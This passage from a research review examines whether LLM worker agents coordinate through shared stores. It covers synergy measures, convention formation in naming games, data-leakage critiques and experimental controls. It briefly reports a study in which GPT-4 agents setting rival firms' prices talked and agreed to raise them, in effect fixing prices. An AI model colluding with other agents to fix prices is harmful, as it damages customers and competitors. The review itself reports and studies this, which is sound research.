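Riedl also tested whether the information measures predict which groups succeed. Neither synergy nor redundancy did so alone, but their interaction did ($\beta=0.24$, $p=0.014$). If $p_s$ is the probability of success, $S$ is synergy and $R$ is redundancy, the model has the form

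$$\ln\frac{p_s}{1-p_s}=\dots+\beta_S S+\beta_R R+0.24\,SR.$$

Each additional unit of redundancy therefore multiplies the odds ratio for a unit of synergy by $e^{0.24}\approx1.27$. Riedl interprets this to mean that a group benefits from different contributions when its members are also aligned on the goal.

This is plausible, and similar to findings in human teams, but the evidence is correlational. Riedl randomised the prompts, not the amounts of synergy and redundancy, so something else about a group could have affected both its scores and its success. A further analysis estimated that the theory-of-mind prompt's effect through increased synergy was 3.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval that just reaches zero ($p=0.053$).

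Groups also stop playing once they succeed, so failing groups have longer to develop patterns that the measures can detect. Riedl therefore used only the first ten rounds. About 23% of groups had finished before then, so he gave extra weight to remaining groups with similarly difficult targets.

### Short games and unstable estimates

Ten rounds are very little data for these measures. Riedl sorts each agent's guesses into two bins, high and low, so a pair of agents has four possible current states and four possible next states. That makes 16 combinations, and ten rounds provide only nine transitions from one round to the next. Even if the current and next states were unrelated, a standard approximation gives an average apparent information of

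$$\frac{(4-1)(4-1)}{2\times 9\ln 2}\approx0.7\text{ bits},$$

when the most possible is two. Chance patterns in short data look like information.

Riedl corrects for the bias in some analyses. Subtracting the score computed on shuffled data also removes much of it, because short shuffled games have the same bias. The results are still sensitive to the methods used. With a more conservative estimator and definition of redundancy, the share of groups with significant emergence capacity fell from about 32% to 20%.

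When Riedl used three bins instead of two, the answer depended on the baseline. These are the p-values for emergence capacity:

| Baseline | Plain | Personas | Personas and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line trend removed | 0.0004 | $3.2\times10^{-6}$ | 0.991 |
| Simulated binary search removed | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Every prompt except the theory-of-mind prompt seems to produce synergy with one baseline, while only the theory-of-mind prompt seems to with the other. Riedl trusts the simulated baseline more because it removes the effect of agents following the feedback independently, and attributes the 0.991 to sparse data. That preference is reasonable, but with the simulated baseline, the plain groups, which received neither personas nor an instruction to complement each other, show no sign of emergence capacity.

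The tests are also better at detecting a tendency across many groups than coordination in any particular one, so they are of little use to an engineer who has only the log of a single run. For the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of GPT-4.1's groups had a p-value below 0.05, less than the 5% or so expected by chance. Combining all 600 p-values still gave a highly significant result, which can happen if many groups fall just short of the threshold. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the combined test was not significant ($p=0.662$), although the test in the table above was highly significant for two of the three prompts.

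### A game without visible work

Even a perfectly reliable result from this game would not show what happens when workers can see each other's output. The agents were connected only through shared feedback, which depended on everyone's guesses but didn't reveal any of them, so an agent couldn't skip work a peer had done or copy a peer's successful method. The game can show that agents adjust to a group result, which is a different and perhaps harder problem than reading a filled row in a table.

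The strongest alignment appeared under the theory-of-mind prompt, which told agents to consider whether others were guessing high or low and to compensate. $I_3$ rose only when agents had this instruction. Because Riedl assigned prompts at random, this is good evidence that a prompt can change how a group behaves, but it doesn't show that agents coordinate unprompted. The statistic uses only the guesses, so it gives the same value whether agents complement each other on their own initiative or because they were told to. Separating those explanations requires experiments that vary the instructions.

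### Whether emergence should mean synergy

Riedl and Rosas argue that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They also want anyone claiming emergence to specify the parts, the outcome, the time interval, the definition of redundancy, and what the null model preserves and destroys. Meeting these requirements would answer much of La Malfa and colleagues' criticism and improve most reports of emergence, even for readers who reject the definition.

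This definition of emergence is a poor fit for workers that share a table, because coordination can remove the synergy it measures. Suppose two workers each toss a coin to decide whether to research row 14, and the outcome is whether exactly one of them does. This is the exclusive-or example again, with one bit of synergy, although neither worker knows that the other exists. If worker 2 instead looks at the table and researches the row only if worker 1 has left it, exactly one worker does the row every time. The outcome no longer varies, so the workers' choices have no uncertainty to reduce, and the synergy is zero even though the workers now coordinate.

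A different outcome might give a better answer, and Riedl and Rosas say the theory doesn't determine which outcome to choose. But then a researcher has to know roughly what form the coordination takes before the statistic can detect it.

Copying causes a similar problem. A worker that switches to a peer's database becomes more like that peer, which adds redundancy and lowers the practical criterion. According to Riedl and Rosas, full observability lowers synergy and partial observability raises it. A workboard could therefore reduce a group's score even when it helps the group.

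Riedl and Rosas reply to those who prefer simpler measures that such measures mix up synergy and redundancy, but they accept that researchers needn't calculate a full decomposition every time. They present the decomposition partly as a vocabulary for explaining what other measures capture, which is a weaker claim and easier to accept than a rule about what counts as emergent. Their case for such a rule relies partly on Riedl's guessing game. They describe its results as corroborated by various robustness tests, even though the three-bin tests give opposite results. Both researchers also helped to develop the methods they recommend.

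For a shared store, a more direct measure may be transfer entropy, which Liardi and colleagues also examine. It is the extra information that one worker's present state gives about another's next state, beyond what the second worker's own present state gives:

$$T_{1\to2}=H(X_{2,t+1}\mid X_{2,t})-H(X_{2,t+1}\mid X_{2,t},X_{1,t}).$$

Transfer entropy between two of the random particles is zero without a spring and rises as the spring gets stronger. For the bridge table, it would measure whether worker 1's latest entry helps predict where worker 2 searches next. It could still be positive if both workers were following the same list of search results and worker 2 was one step behind, so to suggest influence, it would need to be higher with a shared board than with private ones.

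## Coordination that comes from training or from being copies of one model

Workers can coordinate even when they see none of each other's work and nothing in their prompts or tools calls for it. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, which helps when they have to agree and hurts when they have to choose differently. In experiments, though, copies match each other less reliably than one might expect from their shared weights. Training can also teach a model how to behave in a group, but this effect is harder to measure because researchers can't use an untrained model as a control.

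### Two workers with the same favourite source

Suppose two workers each need a source for the span lengths of suspension bridges. Both run a model that picks an engineering database 80% of the time, Wikipedia 10% and news articles 10%. If they choose independently, they pick the same source with probability

$$0.8^2+0.1^2+0.1^2=0.66.$$

Now suppose that the workers pick the same source in 68% of runs with a shared table and about 66% of runs with private tables. Seeing the shared table then adds only about two percentage points. But the log often shows worker 2 reading an entry that names the database and then using that database, so someone who read only the log could wrongly conclude that worker 2 had adopted a peer's method.

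A worker running a different model, with an 80% preference for Wikipedia and 10% for each of the others, would match one of these workers only 17% of the time. In general, if two models pick source $i$ with probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$,

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i^2+\sum_i q_i^2}{2}-\sum_i p_iq_i=\frac12\sum_i(p_i-q_i)^2\ge 0.$$

On average, two copies of one model make the same choice at least as often as two different models do. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern in games where players try to match each other's choices without communicating. Pairing models from one family improved coordination, although people still did better on some tasks.

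The same tendency makes it harder for workers to choose differently when they have to. Two copies with identical prompts that choose independently between two options will differ at most half the time. To do better, they need some difference between them, such as a worker number. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested models in games against copies of themselves and found that games requiring different choices were the hardest. Two recent models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, still beat the game-theoretic baseline in nearly all the two-player games.

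### When copies misread each other

The inequality applies only when both workers face the same choice. If one sends a signal and the other interprets it, even identical models can fail to coordinate. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this in nine small games. Even copies of one model often failed, although Abrahamsson and colleagues summarise the results as good coordination between copies and poor coordination between different models.

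In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal to Bob by turning a light on or leaving it off, which loses no points, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Either player can also end the game for a small reward. The light could mean "cat" or "dog" equally well, and the players can't agree on a meaning beforehand. If Bob reads the light correctly with probability $q$, signalling earns $20q-10$ points on average, while removing the wall guarantees 5. Alice should therefore signal only if she is more than 75% sure that Bob will read the light her way.

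Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat", so it succeeded when paired with itself. GPT-5.2, playing Bob in one game with Gemini, concluded that the natural meaning was "dog". When different models played together, average scores were well below the safe 5 points. But several models had no consistent convention. When Hayler and colleagues gave each model the same situation 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so the light gave Bob no information.

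The models did worse when told that they were playing with an identical copy. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time without this information, but only about 5% of the time with it. The rest of the time, it turned on the light regardless of the animal. It acted as though its copy would understand the signal, but the light had no stable meaning. When paired with themselves, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of the nine games.

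Hayler and colleagues also asked models to write programs that play both roles, then paired programs from separate runs. Even programs by the same model often used conflicting rules. Some put the animals and the light settings in alphabetical order, which pairs "cat" with "off". Others treated the light as a binary digit or matched "cat" with "on". An alphabetical rule is also unreliable across languages, since in German the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*).

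Newer models do much better at a related task. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), coding agents had up to two hours to write and test a program that would cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The games included Overcooked V2, in which two players prepare food in a shared kitchen. Each run had a fresh workspace and a differently worded prompt. On one kitchen layout, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 213 points when paired with themselves and 211 when paired with programs from its other runs. An older method, in which agents learn by playing with themselves, scored 195 and 40 in the same two comparisons. On another layout, however, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 209 to 120 when the paired programs came from different runs.

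Programs by different models also worked together, and the best pair was GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. So language models do not always coordinate poorly with different models. But these agents could test and revise their programs, which Hayler's models could not do, and Chirra and colleagues found that revision was important for consistently good results. Greater capability did not reliably help in the one-shot light game, where GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

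### Two copies with half a maze each

Working with a copy can also be harder than working alone. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Each model first solved mazes alone, either from the full map or from two partial maps that together showed every cell. Then two copies of the model received one partial map each and had to agree on every move in a conversation of up to 50 turns. The researchers ran each arrangement 100 times per model. The score is $(a-b)/a$, where $a$ is the number of steps in the shortest route and $b$ is the number of steps from the last valid position to the goal, so reaching the goal scores 1.

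Nearly all the models did worse with a copy than alone, and the researchers think context and turn limits are unlikely to explain the drop. In one failed conversation, two copies of Grok 3 used different notation even though they had the same weights. One gave positions as row and column, while the other read them as column and row. The mistake was hard to notice from the start and goal because both lay on the diagonal, where the coordinates are the same either way. Workers that write notes in a shared store could run into the same problem.

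Mixed pairs did not always do worse. The table gives average scores for two OpenAI models.

| Model that speaks first | Partner | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 |
| o3 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | o3 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 |

GPT-4.1 mini did much better when paired with o3 than with a copy of itself, especially when o3 spoke first. A single opening message from o3 improved a conversation that two copies of the weaker model then finished by themselves. In that message, o3 set out a coordinate system and asked for the missing cells. Pairs of copies were less likely to disagree than mixed pairs (odds ratio 0.60), but they could still agree on a bad route.

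The experiments used models from 2025 and openly required every pair to cooperate. They therefore show what shared weights contribute under that requirement, but leave open whether workers would coordinate unprompted.

### A convention that nobody chose

The best-known claim that language models coordinate spontaneously comes from the naming game, a standard way to study how a group settles on a shared word. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran it with groups of 24 agents in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; *Science Advances*, 2025). At each step, the software paired two agents at random, and each picked one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent could see its last five interactions, but its prompt did not mention a wider group.

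Groups running three of the four models settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round, while those running the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Some letters won more often than others, even for models that showed no significant preference on their first turn. The researchers traced this bias using a version with only two letters. After a match, an agent almost always repeated the successful letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched. By its third turn, it treated the two letters differently. For example, an agent with two mismatches in its memory chose M 85% of the time, but when the researchers swapped M and Q throughout that memory, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

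Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that convergence was partly built in, because the simulation's code narrows an agent's stock of words to the last one that matched. Their broader objection was that the models' training text probably included research on such games, a problem known as data leakage. They showed the game's description to 14 models, ten times each. Most identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best strategy. A smaller number, though still many, predicted that the game would converge.

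Barrie and Törnberg conclude that agents forming a convention and agents reproducing what they have read would behave the same way. In terms of probability, let $D$ be the record of a game. The odds between the two explanations change according to

$$\frac{P(\text{interaction}\mid D)}{P(\text{recall}\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid\text{interaction})}{P(D\mid\text{recall})}\times\frac{P(\text{interaction})}{P(\text{recall})}.$$

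If both explanations predict the record equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the record gives no evidence for one over the other. To tell them apart, researchers need a result that recall would not predict.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) offer several arguments against the data leakage explanation. When they asked models whether the game involved one opponent or a population, the models always said one opponent. If a model followed its stated strategy of locking in the first success, it would prevent a group from agreeing, since different pairs would lock in different letters. Small groups of agents that always used another letter could overturn an established convention, and groups running Llama 3.1 sometimes switched conventions without such a group pushing them. In response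 to the objection about the code, they say that the update rule is standard in naming games and that local agreement doesn't guarantee agreement across a group.

This is a good answer to the claim that the models were reciting a known outcome, because nothing in the literature could have told them which letter to choose, and the agents clearly responded to their partners. But training may still have supplied the rule for responding, which would be a broader kind of leakage. An agent that had learned to repeat successes and switch after failures would also follow a determined minority. The researchers accept that such a rule may come from prior knowledge and don't consider that a problem. The prompt also gave agents a reason to match by telling them to maximise their points, so their attempt to agree was less spontaneous than their choice of letter.

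### What later naming games add

In their next experiment, reported in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Flint, Aiello and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words for every possible memory. They then ran the game with simple simulated agents that drew from these probabilities, and the results closely matched those from groups of real models. The outcome of the group's repeated interactions can therefore be predicted from one model's responses across possible memories, but not from its first choice alone.

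Above a certain group size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For the pair "her" and "his", groups running Qwen and Phi models favoured "her", while groups running GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 favoured "his", even though the individual models had nearly identical initial preferences. Someone who tested only one model could easily mistake that model's result for a general tendency of groups.

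Agents don't need a reward to agree, either. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, removed the points, and groups of 24 GPT-4o agents still settled on one of three names. He explains this with a null model in which agents have no preferences. Each of $N$ agents holds a probability for each of $K$ names. When it hears a name, it moves its probabilities a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards that name. Let $U$ be the sum of the squares of the group's average probabilities, which is $1/K$ when all names are equally likely and 1 when everyone agrees. Starting from equal probabilities, the expected change after one exchange is

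$$E[\Delta U]=\frac{\alpha^2}{N^2}\left(1-\frac1K\right)>0.$$

Agents treat each other's random choices as evidence, so chance alone pushes the group towards agreement. As groups grow, slight preferences matter more relative to chance. With the names "Dog" and "Cat", groups of eight GPT-4o agents varied in which name they settled on, but groups of 800 always settled on "Cat".

Tanaka's result weakens the idea that agents agree only because they recognise a game with payoffs. Training is still part of the explanation, because the model learned its readiness to treat a partner's word as evidence. In groups that mix models, that readiness may determine which model's convention the group adopts. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports naming games with seven model families in which the stronger model's convention took over, because larger models more consistently repeat the name that is most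 common in their memory.

### Which test would decide

The most direct test of data leakage would compare two models trained in the same way, except that one never saw any text about coordination games. If groups of each model formed conventions equally well, knowledge of those texts could not explain the result. Barrie and Törnberg think the problem can't be solved without this kind of control over the training data, which few researchers have.

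An easier test would change the game so that the familiar answer is wrong. For example, agents might gain points for matching twice but lose points if they match a third time. A model reciting the usual result would settle on one letter, while a model responding to the rules would keep changing letters. This could rule out recital as the explanation, but not general reasoning skills that the model acquired in training.

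Researchers can also check whether a model knows enough to reproduce a result. *Machine Spirits* (2026) does this for an experiment on price bubbles in asset markets. Several models could name the original study and its main findings, but none knew that the bubble had peaked near 1,000, and they generally guessed 100 to 300. When Chirra and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to name the six kitchen layouts in Overcooked V2, it got none right, although its programs outperformed all earlier methods on those layouts. For the naming game, researchers could ask a model to predict which letter its copies would choose and how large a minority could overturn that choice. If the model could not predict these, but groups of its copies repeatedly produced the same results, recall would be a poor explanation.

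*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) suggests comparing a base model, trained only to predict text, with the version further trained to follow instructions, to see at which stage a habit arose. In an experiment the paper summarises, models often abandoned a correct answer when the prompt showed several participants giving the same wrong one. Further training reduced this sharply in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 but only slightly in Mistral and Qwen2, whose base models already conformed little. Flint Ashery and colleagues report that their results also hold in models without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is therefore not necessary for the conventions, but the base models had still learned from human text.

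### Models trained to work in parallel

Some developers train for teamwork directly. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained the "agent swarm" of Kimi K2.5, a model it released in January 2026. It trained the swarm's orchestrator by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, and kept the workers fixed. If all the agents had learned at once, it would have been hard to tell which deserved credit for a correct answer. Early in training, the reward included a bonus for using parallel workers, because the orchestrator otherwise tended to do everything in sequence.

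This training improved how the orchestrator divides work, but it didn't teach the workers to respond to each other's results. A worker that keeps to its assigned part is still following a script, even if the orchestrator learned to write it. Training the workers themselves would matter more for the claims about shared stores. A worker trained in teams might learn to check a board before starting, or to leave alone a task another worker has claimed, and it would later do so without any instruction in its prompt.

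Developers have reasons to train models to work together. Hayler and colleagues note that companies may optimise models to work with copies of themselves, for instance as helpers within one product. Chirra and colleagues report that about 10,000 agents worked together on the recent Navier–Stokes breakthrough in mathematics. Better coordination is valuable in a team of that size, but we can't tell from the team's success whether the developer trained the workers, the orchestrator or neither to coordinate.

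### Unprompted does not mean untrained

Even if an experimenter removes every sentence about peers from the prompt, the model may have learned to coordinate during training. Coordination in the experiment would still count as emergent, but it would not show that coordination arises wherever language models can see each other's work.

Where the behaviour came from matters little to someone who runs one particular model. If GPT-6 Astra's workers reliably use each other's entries under a given product's prompts and tools, they will probably keep doing so whether the behaviour came from human text, practice in teams or general problem-solving. The engineer needs to test it again when the model changes, because an update could remove it even if the prompt stays the same.

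The source of the coordination matters much more for a claim about groups in general. Fifty runs with copies of one model all sample the same training, so they can't show what another model would do. Abrahamsson and colleagues' workers ranged from saving their results in every run to never saving them, depending on the model. Even the wording habits that De Marzo and colleagues estimated on the wikis are specific to the agents that wrote there. A general claim requires testing models from several developers, both in separate groups and in mixed teams, where shared weights can't explain why workers behave alike.

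## Experiments that separate visibility from prompts and tools

To test whether seeing peers' work changes what workers do, an experimenter has to compare runs that differ in only one respect. The table pairs each rival explanation with a control, using the suspension bridge example.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt asks for the behaviour | Remove or reword the line that asks for it | Workers still skip rows that peers have filled |
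| A tool enforces it | Use a plain file without locks, a checklist or rejected writes | Workers still rarely repeat each other's rows |
| The orchestrator assigned it | Give every worker the whole table | Workers still spread out over different rows |
| The workers share weights | Give each worker a private store, and also test teams of different models | Duplicates are rarer with a shared store than with private ones, in mixed teams too |
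| Extra information helps by itself | Show workers a board recorded in another run | Duplicates are rarer with the live board than with the recorded one |

### Removing words and rules

*Shall We Team Up* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) put GPT-4 agents in competitive situations and kept phrases such as "you may cooperate" and "price war" out of the prompts. In one situation, two agents set prices for rival firms. Without conversation, prices settled near 7, above the competitive price of 6. When the agents talked, they agreed to raise prices and ended near 8, the best price for both firms together. The comparison is good evidence that talking mattered. The prompt contained no instruction to fix prices, but it gave the agents a reason and an opportunity to do so by encouraging them to ask each other questions and discuss anything that might raise their profits. The software also made them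 talk in every round.

Prompts that steer agents more than necessary are still common. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in its September 2026 version, reports an audit of 576 simulations of group behaviour, in which six language models judged that 50.6% of the prompts did this. Among the studies of collaboration and division of labour that gave enough detail to rate, only 27.8% avoided such steering. These ratings are rough, because the models agreed only moderately with human judges.

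The same researchers took an earlier simulation of fake news and removed the instruction that agents show confirmation bias. The share of agents that believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. Any edit to a prompt might change behaviour, so they also compared the two versions after paraphrasing the rest of the prompt. The gap narrowed to 16 points. Someone who removes "skip rows that another worker has filled" from a prompt could similarly test several wordings of the rest.

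The description of the task can also prompt coordination. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) reports that whether agents contacted their peers depended on whether the task named documents the peers held, not on whether a directory of peers was available. The tasks in the shared-store experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues likewise named the value each worker lacked. Experimenters should therefore vary the task's wording as well as any instructions about coordination.

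Tool rules need a separate test because designers often add visibility and enforcement together. *Global Coherence* (2026) reports that teams shown a live count of a shared budget still overspent it until some part of the system controlled the spending. If a designer had added the count and the control at the same time, the control's effect might have been credited to the count. For the bridge table, the plain file can still stop workers from erasing each other's entries, since that rule doesn't stop two workers from researching the same bridge.

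### A board that cannot respond

A shared board may also contain examples of the right format or names of good sources, which could help a worker that had no live peers. To test this, an experimenter can replay a board from another run of the same task. Entries appear at the times recorded in that run, and the current workers can't affect them.

Each worker should see a recording of a different run. If all five workers saw the same recording, they would all avoid the same rows and crowd into the rest, which would raise the duplicate rate. If a live board reduces duplicates and separate recordings don't, the workers are adjusting to what their current peers are doing. If both kinds of board improve the accuracy of the entries equally, the improvement comes from the information on the board and doesn't require live peers.

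The recorded board should also contain about as much text as the live one. *Collective Emergent Alignment* (2026) describes a similar control, in which agents receive randomly chosen fact cards from peers. The number of cards at each step matches a recorded run, and their total length is within about 2% of that of the cards the system chose. However, each agent has only two possible cards, so the control shows the same cards as the system whenever the system chooses both. A replayed board would have the same weakness near the end of a run, when nearly every row is full in both versions.

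Irrelevant text is a simpler control for the effect of having more to read. In *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (Liu, 2026), five GPT-4o agents repeatedly answered questions about gender stereotypes. Liu measured how much each agent's answers shifted between rounds, relative to agents working alone. The ratio was 0.80 when agents saw the average of their peers' answers, 0.98 without communication, and 1.08 when Wikipedia text replaced the peers' answers. So extra text alone did not make the answers steadier. But the messages containing the peer average also repeated the agent's own previous answer and suggested how much weight to give it. Because no condition showed agents only their own answers, Liu treats the reduction as an upper limit on the peers' influence.

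Working together can also give each worker more computation. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had groups of eight copies of a model spend 30 rounds discussing how to divide a budget, then measured how far their answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire had moved. In two scenarios, the answers moved 0.92 and 0.91 points more than those of copies that had the same background documents but no discussion. When copies made the same number of model calls alone, their answers still moved 0.69 and 0.71 points more than those of the copies with only the documents. About three quarters of the apparent effect of discussion therefore occurred without a partner, and the remainder was not statistically significant.

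Equal limits do not guarantee equal use, either. In the game experiment by Park and colleagues, every agent had the same limit, but teams produced nearly twice as much text as the same number of separate agents. The extra text doesn't explain the teams' advantage, because separate agents needed several times more text to reach the same success rate. If a study reported only the limits, readers couldn't rule out extra text as the explanation.

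### Four conditions instead of two

Removing one component at a time can give misleading results when two components work together. Suppose an experimenter tests the bridge workers with private and shared tables, and with and without the instruction "check the table before each search and skip any row that another worker has done or claimed". These are constructed duplicate rates for the four conditions:

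| | No instruction | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Private tables | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Shared table | 0.38 | 0.15 |

The duplicate rate falls by 30 percentage points between the first condition and the last:

$$0.45-0.15=\underbrace{0.07}_{\text{visibility alone}}+\underbrace{0.01}_{\text{instruction alone}}+\underbrace{0.22}_{\text{only with both}}.$$

Sharing the table without the instruction gives the 7 points. The instruction has almost no effect when tables are private, because each worker finds only its own rows. The other 22 points appear only when workers can see each other's rows and have the instruction to use them.

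Now suppose the experimenter starts with the finished system, which has both visible tables and the instruction, and makes the tables private. The duplicate rate rises from 0.15 to 0.44. This system therefore needs its shared table to avoid 29 points of duplication, but visibility alone doesn't account for all 29, because 22 of them also depend on the instruction. Removing the instruction instead would raise the rate by 23 points. The two increases add up to 52 points, more than the total improvement of 30, because both include the same 22. Web2BigTable reports this kind of comparison, with the workboard switched off and the rest of the system kept.

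In this example, the evidence for emergent coordination is the 7-point difference, which is also the easiest to miss. Suppose the duplicate rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.10. With $n$ runs in each condition, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of

$$0.10\sqrt{2/n}.$$

With ten runs per condition, the standard error is 4.5 points, so the 29-point effect is more than six times its standard error, but the 7-point effect is only 1.6 times. With 50 runs per condition, the standard error is 2 points, and the 7-point effect is also clear.

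These calculations count runs because workers in the same run affect each other. Zheng and colleagues analyse their groups in the same way, treating each as one observation. If $m$ workers share a run and their results have a correlation of $r$, then $n$ runs provide about as much information as

$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent workers. For 50 runs of five workers and a correlation of 0.5, that is 83 workers, not 250.

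Abrahamsson and colleagues used the same four-condition design, and nearly the whole effect for GPT-6 Astra required both the shared store and the clause about checking it again. They ran the conditions one after another, with different random tasks in each. A future experiment could use the same tasks in all four conditions and mix the order of the runs. Then a change to the model during the experiment, or an easy batch of tasks, would be less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the store.

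The instruction in the bridge example also combines two requests, to look at the table and to skip certain rows. An experimenter could separate them by having the software put the current table into each worker's context before every search, without telling the worker what to do with it. If the duplicate rate then fell to around 0.15, workers would need help only with looking at the table. If it stayed near 0.38, they would also need to be told how to respond to what they saw.

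### Changing entries in the store

An experimenter can test the influence of a single entry in a shared table by changing it. For example, the software could mark row 14, the Humber Bridge, as done although no worker has researched it. If at least one worker researches the bridge in 44 of 50 ordinary runs but in only 15 of 50 runs with the false mark, the mark must have kept workers away. The experimenter should choose the row at random in each run and make the false mark look exactly like a real one.

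If workers research the bridge as often as before, the log can help explain why. Workers that never read the row don't show how they would have reacted to it. Those that read it and researched the bridge anyway may have ignored the mark or noticed that something was wrong. Adding plausible values to the row would make a false entry harder to detect and test whether workers check a peer's results before relying on them.

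False marks also occur by accident. *The Agent Board* includes records from a working board whose software marked a delegated task as done whenever the worker stopped, even if it had failed. The failure was recorded in the worker's output files but not on the board. An agent that had seen the output posted a second task with a better description, so it did not rely on the mark alone. One case can't show how often agents check more than the mark.

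Hiding a true entry tests whether workers need to see it to avoid a finished row. If a worker fills row 14 and the software immediately hides the entry from its peers, a second worker that relies on the table should sometimes research the bridge again. If none does, something else is probably keeping them away, such as an assignment or a shared habit of starting elsewhere. The software must hide the entry before any peer reads it.

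Delaying updates tests whether workers use recent information. In the earlier example of five workers with ten-minute tasks, the risk of duplicating a peer's task was 0.25% when claims appeared after six seconds and 20% without claims. With a five-minute delay, each of a worker's four peers has a 50% chance of holding a task that still looks open, and the risk is about 11%. If the measured duplicate rate rises with the delay as these figures predict, workers are probably using the claims. If it doesn't change, they may be checking too rarely for the delay to matter.

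A delay can also cause other errors. In an example from *CoAgent*, one agent repairs a faulty setting while another still has the old value in its context. The second agent may act on a fault that no longer exists. Experimenters should therefore count mistaken repairs and overwritten work as well as duplicates.

### Replaying one decision

A whole run contains many decisions, and a change to the table can alter all the later ones. To isolate one decision, an experimenter can save a worker's context and the store just before the worker reads the table. The software then runs the worker forward from that point many times, sometimes with the true table and sometimes with row 14 blank. If the worker skips the bridge in 46 of 50 replays with the true table and in 12 of 50 with the blank row, the entry raised the chance of skipping by

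$$\frac{46}{50}-\frac{12}{50}=0.68.$$

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes this method for a search agent. The method deletes one of ten search results, keeps everything before that step the same, and attributes any later difference to the missing result. That attribution is sound only if the agent would repeat its original behaviour when rerun with all ten results, and language models often don't.

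In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed days of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify hidden opponents, to see whether rewording one player's speech would change the others' votes. Even with no rewording, 14.2% of those votes differed from the original. Simpler or more elaborate language raised the figure by about 2 points, which was within the range of chance. Without the unaltered replays for comparison, someone could have credited the rewording with changing about 16% of the votes.

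A few repetitions reduce this problem but don't remove it. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a method that runs three pairs of replays with one memory changed and takes the majority result. If each replay had an independent 14.2% chance of differing from the original, at least two of three would still differ about 5% of the time. That is too often for an experimenter who replays hundreds of decisions and reports the most striking ones. It is better to choose the decisions by a fixed rule and compare rates over many replays. The software also has to restore the state of the tools, so that a web search returns the same pages each time.

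Replaying one worker's choice measures that worker's immediate response, but the choice may also affect its peers. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes a method called C3, which fixes the history up to one agent's decision, tries alternative actions, and measures how well the whole group does afterwards. For the bridge workers, this could show whether skipping row 14 led to a fuller table or just moved the duplication to another row.

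### What workers write about their reasons

A worker may write, "Row 14 is already done, so I'll take row 15." This suggests that it skipped row 14 because of the entry there, but it might have skipped the row anyway. If the worker still skips row 14 in most replays where the row is blank, now writing that the bridge in that row looks hard to research, the entry had little to do with the decision.

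Caution is necessary because editing a model's written reasoning may have little effect on what the model does. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) changed what a model had written about whether a file was locked. In one version of the task, the edit moved the model towards the matching command only about a quarter as far as a full swap did. In another, it had almost no effect. One edited passage described a file as unlocked, but the model kept to its earlier plan and left the file alone. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a general test that replaces one reasoning step with a contradictory one and checks whether the final answer changes.

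The count also depends on how readers interpret the text. The search by Abrahamsson and colleagues found 21 workers that referred explicitly to another party, but a small monitoring model flagged as many as 140 of the same 381 workers because it counted remarks such as "check for C_A again". Such remarks can help experimenters choose which steps to replay, but the replays are much stronger evidence.

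### Software that creates or hides coordination

An experiment with good controls can still produce wrong results if the software misreads the workers' replies or miscounts their actions. The experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues is unusually informative about these errors because they could compare the original and rebuilt versions.

In the rebuilt version with new wording, the software accepted a reply only if the whole reply was a single JSON command. Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote a sentence before the command, so the software rejected 309 of its replies and excluded all 50 runs. A looser rule that ignored text outside the outermost braces would have accepted 308 of those replies. With that rule and the original prompts, the same model lost no runs, and workers read a peer's entry in all 50. Counting the excluded runs as failures would have produced a rate of zero for one of the most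 consistent models in the study.

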